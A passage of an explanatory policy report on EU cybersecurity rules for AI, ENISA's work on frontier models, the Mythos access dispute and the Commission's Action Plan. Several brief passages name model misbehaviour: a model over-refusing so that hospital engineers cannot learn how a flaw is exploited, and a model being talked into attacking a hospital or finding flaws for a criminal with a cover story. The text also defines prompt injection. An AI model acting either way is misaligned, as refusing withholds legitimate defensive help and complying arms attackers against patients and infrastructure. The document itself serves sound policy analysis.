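|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers' reporting duties under the CRA |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment |
| 11 December 2027 | The CRA's remaining duties, including reporting by organisations that support open-source software |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in products covered by certain other EU safety laws |

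The recruitment company therefore already has to report exploited security flaws, even in versions it sold years ago. Most of its other duties under the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act begin nine days apart in December 2027.

### The new AI security standards

The draft standard prEN 18282 is meant to give detail to Article 15. A joint CEN-CENELEC working group on cybersecurity for AI systems wrote it, which is the kind of cooperation between specialists that ENISA's 2023 report had recommended. The draft went out for comment in May 2026, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's entry for it, gives 15 July as the end of the public enquiry. The standard can create a presumption of conformity only once it is final and cited in the Official Journal.

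CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out a procedure like ENISA's. The provider identifies the system's assets, weaknesses and threats, decides which risks matter, chooses defences, tests them and documents the results. The draft has separate measures for each of the five problems in Article 15, and its tests include simulated attacks on the system. These sections address ENISA's complaint about testing, at least in outline.

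The draft defines both direct prompt injection, which the attacker types in, and indirect prompt injection, which is contained in material the system processes. But its section on threats to generative AI is only about a page long, which seems short given that many new products use language models. Some of the draft's other measures apply to them too.

The draft doesn't cover ordinary IT security, so a provider could follow every clause and still leave the server that stores its model badly protected. The CRA's requirements should fill this gap for products under that law. Providers of other high-risk systems will need separate standards or their own evidence for this part of Article 15.

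ETSI has finished a standard for AI security, EN 304 223, developed from a British government code of practice. It sets 13 principles that run from secure design to the end of a system's life, and covers generative AI and indirect prompt injection, according to Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems*. But the Commission addressed its request for AI Act standards to CEN and CENELEC, and ETSI's standard does not create a presumption of conformity under the Act, so it does not give companies the legal certainty that a harmonised standard would. They can use it now as practical guidance, and perhaps as supporting evidence.

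### Are the standards late or too general?

The complaint about delay is justified. The Commission originally wanted the AI standards by April 2025, but prEN 18282, the main security standard, went out for comment more than a year later. If the high-risk duties had begun in August 2026 as planned, companies would have had to comply without it. The Commission gave the lack of standards as a main reason for postponing the duties.

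The standards bodies responded in October 2025 by shortening their procedure. If national members approve a draft AI standard at the enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC can publish it without a second, formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an "exceptional and temporary measure" to meet urgent demand, and says the enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders. But when the bodies skip the formal vote, they leave comments from the enquiry for the next version. If they do this with prEN 18282, companies may have to use a standard with weaknesses that reviewers have already pointed out.

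The complaint about generality is harder to settle. In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), the Joint Research Centre argued that standards for the Act should be clear and prescriptive, and should focus more on AI systems than on the organisations behind them. The draft of prEN 18282 focuses on systems and is meant to provide objective criteria for judging whether a defence is adequate. But it also allows a provider to use another measure when a technique is "not reasonably attainable", as long as the provider justifies this in its documentation. An assessor could find it hard to judge whether such a justification is sound.

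CEN-CENELEC answers in the draft's introduction that techniques for securing AI are still developing and do not suit every system equally well, and ENISA's 2023 findings support this. Some flexibility is also safer than a precise rule that turns out to be wrong. For example, a standard written in 2016 might have required defensive distillation, which researchers defeated soon afterwards. But flexibility is likely to burden small companies most, because they have fewer specialists to choose and justify defences.

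## Frontier models and ENISA's operational role since 2026

In 2026 much of ENISA's attention moved from the security of AI to AI-enabled attacks and the use of AI for cybersecurity, because frontier models, the most capable AI models available or in development, had become very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Their developers, most of them American, restrict who can use the strongest models for this purpose. Europe therefore had to prepare for attacks that used models its defenders could not always access.

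### Evidence on AI-enabled attacks

ENISA surveys cyberattacks in the EU every year. The latest survey, *Threat Landscape 2026*, came out on 22 September 2026 but covers incidents in 2025. ENISA gathered them from open sources and from anonymised information shared by member states and its private partners, according to its *Exploring the evolution of the cyber threat landscape*.

In its survey, ENISA (2026) attributes 51.3% of the recorded activity to denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working, and 39.5% to unauthorised access. Ideology motivated 57.3% of the activity and money 29.3%, while espionage by state-linked groups made up 5.9%. Public administration was the most affected sector, with 31.8%.

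These shares are a poor guide to harm. ENISA considers ransomware the most damaging type of incident in the short term, although it is far less common than denial of service. A survey that uses open sources also probably overstates political activism and understates espionage, because activists tend to announce their attacks and spies try to leave no trace.

The survey finds that criminals, state-linked groups and disinformation campaigns all continued to build AI into their operations. The headline figures do not count attacks that used AI separately, and a victim often cannot tell whether a person or a language model wrote a fraudulent email. The data also end before Anthropic released Mythos, the model at the centre of the access dispute, in April 2026. ENISA expects attackers to use emerging models more, but the 2025 figures cannot confirm that. Comparing them with the previous edition's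 4,875 incidents also reveals little about the trend, because that edition covered July 2024 to June 2025 and overlaps with this one by six months.

A second report, the *2026 Report on the State of Cybersecurity in the Union*, followed on 10 November and also covers 2026. It rates the threat level as "substantial". This means that serious disruption of important organisations and EU bodies is a realistic possibility, according to EconoTimes' *EU Cybersecurity Posture Improves, but Threat Level Remains Substantial* (2026). ENISA gave the same rating in 2024, so the scale is too coarse to show how much AI has changed the threat.

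The report describes AI in more alarming terms than its rating suggests. ENISA warns that AI is industrialising attacks and leaving less time before attackers exploit a flaw, according to Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks and shrinking the time for exploitation* (2026). Kitson (2026), in *European cyber security watchdog*, lists the uses of AI that ENISA found: convincing phishing messages, fake audio and video, deceptive websites, malicious software and a faster search for vulnerabilities. Most of these make familiar attacks easier to carry out. The faster search for vulnerabilities could matter more, since it gives attackers flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

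ENISA also sees AI as a multiplier for defenders, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *AB Siber Güvenlik Ajansı*, a Turkish news report. Member states average 71.53 out of 100 on ENISA's index of cybersecurity capacity, which measures how mature their policies and resources are, not whether they could cope with a sudden wave of newly discovered flaws.

### When flaws become cheap to find

ENISA set out its concerns about such a wave in *ENISA's view on Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era*, a note published on 7 July 2026. Normally someone finds a flaw, the manufacturer writes a fix, and users install it. But attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to work out how to attack anyone who has not updated. This used to take skilled people long enough for many users to install the fix first. ENISA (2026) warns that the time between discovery and exploitation may now be hours or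 even minutes.

Models can also combine several minor flaws into one working attack. An organisation that fixes only flaws rated severe may therefore remain vulnerable to such an attack.

An unnamed company told ENISA that it had about 80 flaws entered in CVE, the global list of known vulnerabilities, in the first quarter of 2025 and close to 500 in the first quarter of 2026. When it began using frontier AI tools, the number rose to about 500 a day. These figures come from a single company, and ENISA does not say how serious the flaws were, but a rise on that scale would overwhelm most teams that check and fix software.

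Volunteers who maintain open-source software were already struggling to handle bug reports. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bug bounty because they could not keep up with the number of reports, many of them poor. Industry has since told ENISA that AI-written reports are now much better. This helps only partly, because someone still has to act on each correct report.

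Some of ENISA's evidence on the speed of attacks is weaker. ENISA states that attackers can exploit a new flaw within 15 minutes of its disclosure, and that the median time from break-in to data theft is 72 minutes. It cites a trade news report on industry research, and security companies have a commercial interest in making attacks look fast.

ENISA also wants defenders to detect and respond to attacks in under ten minutes while keeping human review "firmly in the loop", two aims that are in tension. It recognises the difficulty with software updates, where approval committees may be too slow but an automatic update can break a system. A hospital could perhaps let software isolate an infected laptop at once but require a person to approve an update to its intensive care monitors.

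The note also predicts that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may match the frontier models within 9 to 12 months, or by about mid-2027. It adds that existing models can already give comparable results when experts use them, citing a blog post by AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools. AISLE gave small open models the pieces of code in which Mythos had found flaws, and many of the models spotted the flaws too. Finding a flaw in a selected piece of code is much easier than finding it in a whole operating system, so the test is better evidence of what an expert can do with a small model than of what the model can do alone.

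### The dispute over Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos to a limited group of organisations instead of releasing it to the public. The company said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It limited access so that defenders could fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. The European Commission began talks to get access for the EU.

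ENISA started drafting its July note on 4 May, during the talks. Anthropic offered the agency access around 1 June and released a newer version, Mythos 5, to approved partners that month. The US government was further ahead than ENISA. On 24 June, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* that, according to a US official, Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified systems.

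The offer to ENISA did not lead to immediate access. Over the summer the US government imposed export restrictions and then withdrew them, so access did not depend on Anthropic alone. On 10 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

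Reports of the delay differ because they count from different starting points. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) counts five months of negotiation, while Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) counts three months from when Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners. ENISA had to publish its main advice on frontier models before it could try Mythos 5. Once it could, it still had no access to the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026).

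By then, OpenAI had given ENISA access to its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. ENISA is testing how well Mythos 5 detects vulnerabilities. The Commission's September statement included no results.

### ENISA's tasks in the Action Plan

The Commission published its plan on 7 July, the same day as ENISA's note. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives ENISA a part in five main tasks:

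| Task | Deadline | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint for structured access, led by the Commission | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Due by 31 December |
| Secure testing platform, with the Joint Research Centre | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Due by 31 December |
| Guidance on AI-powered threats | From the third quarter of 2026, with no end date | Started with the July note |
| Better vulnerability services, with the Commission, member states and industry | From the third quarter of 2026, with no end date | Reporting platform open since September, with gaps |
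| Pilot of a campaign for open-source software | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Due by 31 December |

*Structured access* means releasing a powerful model only to vetted users under set conditions. The Blueprint will propose criteria for different kinds of organisation, such as national authorities, power companies and researchers, and explain how to identify them. It will also include security conditions to stop criminals from reaching the model through a poorly protected user. The Commission wants developers to announce planned access programmes early, and it wants a procedure for when a developer or a foreign government withdraws access.

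The testing platform will let organisations try AI models on defensive work without endangering real systems. Some tests will use cyber ranges, which are simulated copies of networks or industrial equipment. ENISA, in coordination with the Joint Research Centre, will decide who may use the platform and combine the results. Participants must bring their own access to a model and pay their own costs. A regional hospital without a developer's approval could therefore test an open model on the platform, but not Mythos.

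The *guidance* should cover both protection against AI-powered attacks and the safe use of AI by defenders, with attention to small companies. ENISA's July note begins to address protection against attacks, but it is aimed mainly at authorities and organisations with security teams. A small business such as a dentist's practice will not run the "continuous simulations against live architectures" that the note describes.

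The *vulnerability services* include the Single Reporting Platform, where manufacturers report exploited flaws, and the European Vulnerability Database, which combines entries from the global CVE list, national response teams and manufacturers. The Commission wants the database to exchange data more easily with other databases, and wants clear guidance on which flaws to fix first. ENISA believes the combined data could also reveal patterns, such as one component that causes problems in many products.

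ENISA recommends two existing tools for deciding which flaws to address first. With the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX), a manufacturer can state whether a flaw in a component affects its product. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. If a hospital's scanner lists 300 flaws, the hospital could use VEX to discard those that do not affect the products it uses and EPSS to rank the rest. However, EPSS is trained on data about past attacks, so it may underrate flaws that used to take too much work to exploit but that AI has made easy to exploit.

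The reporting platform still lacked automatic filing in mid-October. Manual filing is manageable with a few reports, but the Commission is asking for services that work at the speed of AI.

The *open-source campaign* addresses software that volunteers often maintain and companies use for free. ENISA will help map the components on which critical infrastructure depends, then match some projects with sponsors, such as governments or manufacturers, that can provide skilled people or AI tools. It will also compile a catalogue of AI services for fixing flaws. The Commission cites research by the security company Black Duck in which 80% to 89% of the codebases in several critical sectors contained a high-risk or critical vulnerability. The scheme is voluntary, so unglamorous projects may find no sponsor even if many hospitals rely on them. Sponsors would help maintainers most by supplying tested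 fixes, because another list of flaws would only add to their work.

### Testing for usefulness and evaluating risk

The Action Plan distinguishes ENISA's assessments from evaluations under the AI Act. ENISA's platform will show how well a model performs a particular defensive task, while the Commission's AI Office is responsible for evaluating the dangers a model creates and whether its developer's safeguards work.

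The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including large-scale cyberattacks. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce this requirement. It can demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require safeguards. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In serious cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

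Mythos 5 shows why both assessments are necessary. ENISA could run it on a simulated hospital network and check how many planted flaws it finds, how many of its warnings are false, and whether its fixes break the patient records system. The AI Office could check whether the model refuses when someone tries to talk it into attacking the same hospital, whether Anthropic notices suspicious accounts, and how well the company protects the model from theft.

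A good result in one assessment is only weak evidence of a good result in the other. A model that finds every flaw may also find them for a criminal with a plausible cover story. A model with very strict safeguards may be safe but refuse to show a hospital's engineers how an attacker could exploit a flaw, which they may need to know to test a fix.

The AI Office will need outside help, because most leading organisations that evaluate models before release are based outside the EU. The Commission plans to support a European evaluation capacity, but not until 2027. Until then, ENISA may have some of the EU's most relevant practical experience with these models. Sharing that experience with the AI Office would make sense, although the Commission points out that their two jobs need different skills and resources.

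### Who should decide on access

Developers have good reason to restrict access to models like Mythos, because attackers can use them to find the same flaws that defenders can, and each new user adds a chance of misuse or a stolen account. A staged release gives the makers of widely used software time to fix the worst flaws before wider release. The EU accepts this reasoning in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which gives staged access as an example of a safety measure.

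The Commission agrees that restrictions may be justified on safety grounds, but it objects that developers often do not explain how to apply for access or how they choose which organisations get it. European authorities and infrastructure operators may then be unable to use a model in time to protect themselves. This objection is fair even if every refusal was reasonable. A power company that does not know the criteria cannot improve its security to meet them, and nobody outside the developer can tell whether a refusal was due to caution, commercial interest or government pressure.

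The Blueprint may not solve this, because it creates no new obligations for developers. A company can agree with the criteria and still refuse access. The AI Office can demand access to a model for its own evaluation, but that does not give access to organisations such as hospitals. The AI Act's duties apply to models placed on the EU market, so they give the least leverage over a developer that keeps its model out of Europe. Threatening to ban such a model is unlikely to help, since a ban would also keep it off the EU market.

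A voluntary scheme could still help where the obstacle is practical. Anthropic cannot easily judge whether a Slovenian water company is trustworthy, and a European list of vetted organisations would save it the work. The Blueprint would do little if a company refused access for commercial reasons, and nothing if the US banned exports. For those cases the Commission is considering joint purchasing, and ENISA suggests that Europe could use its cybersecurity data to bargain for access. The Commission also wants European frontier models, which it estimates need hundreds of billions of euros in investment. If ENISA is right about open-weight models, both defenders and attackers will have a cheaper alternative by mid-2027.

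### People and money

ENISA considered itself short of staff even before these developments. It acknowledges in the July note that its capacity "may need further reinforcement or reconsideration" to handle a large wave of new vulnerabilities.

The Action Plan reduces ENISA's burden by relying on others. Users of the testing platform pay for their own models, and the Joint Research Centre may be able to upgrade a platform it already has. Sponsors are to provide the labour for the open-source campaign. ENISA still has to vet participants, combine test results, match sponsors with projects and keep its guidance current as new models appear every few months. Three of its five tasks also fall due in the same quarter, soon after the launch of the reporting platform.

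ENISA would need about 16 full-time staff to spend 15 minutes checking each of the 500 flaws a day that one company reported. In practice, manufacturers and national teams do most of this checking, and the law requires reports only of flaws that attackers are already exploiting. ENISA can probably manage a small pilot and a modest testing platform with its current staff. But it could not take over the checking if manufacturers and national teams fell behind, and the July note warns that they may need reinforcement too.
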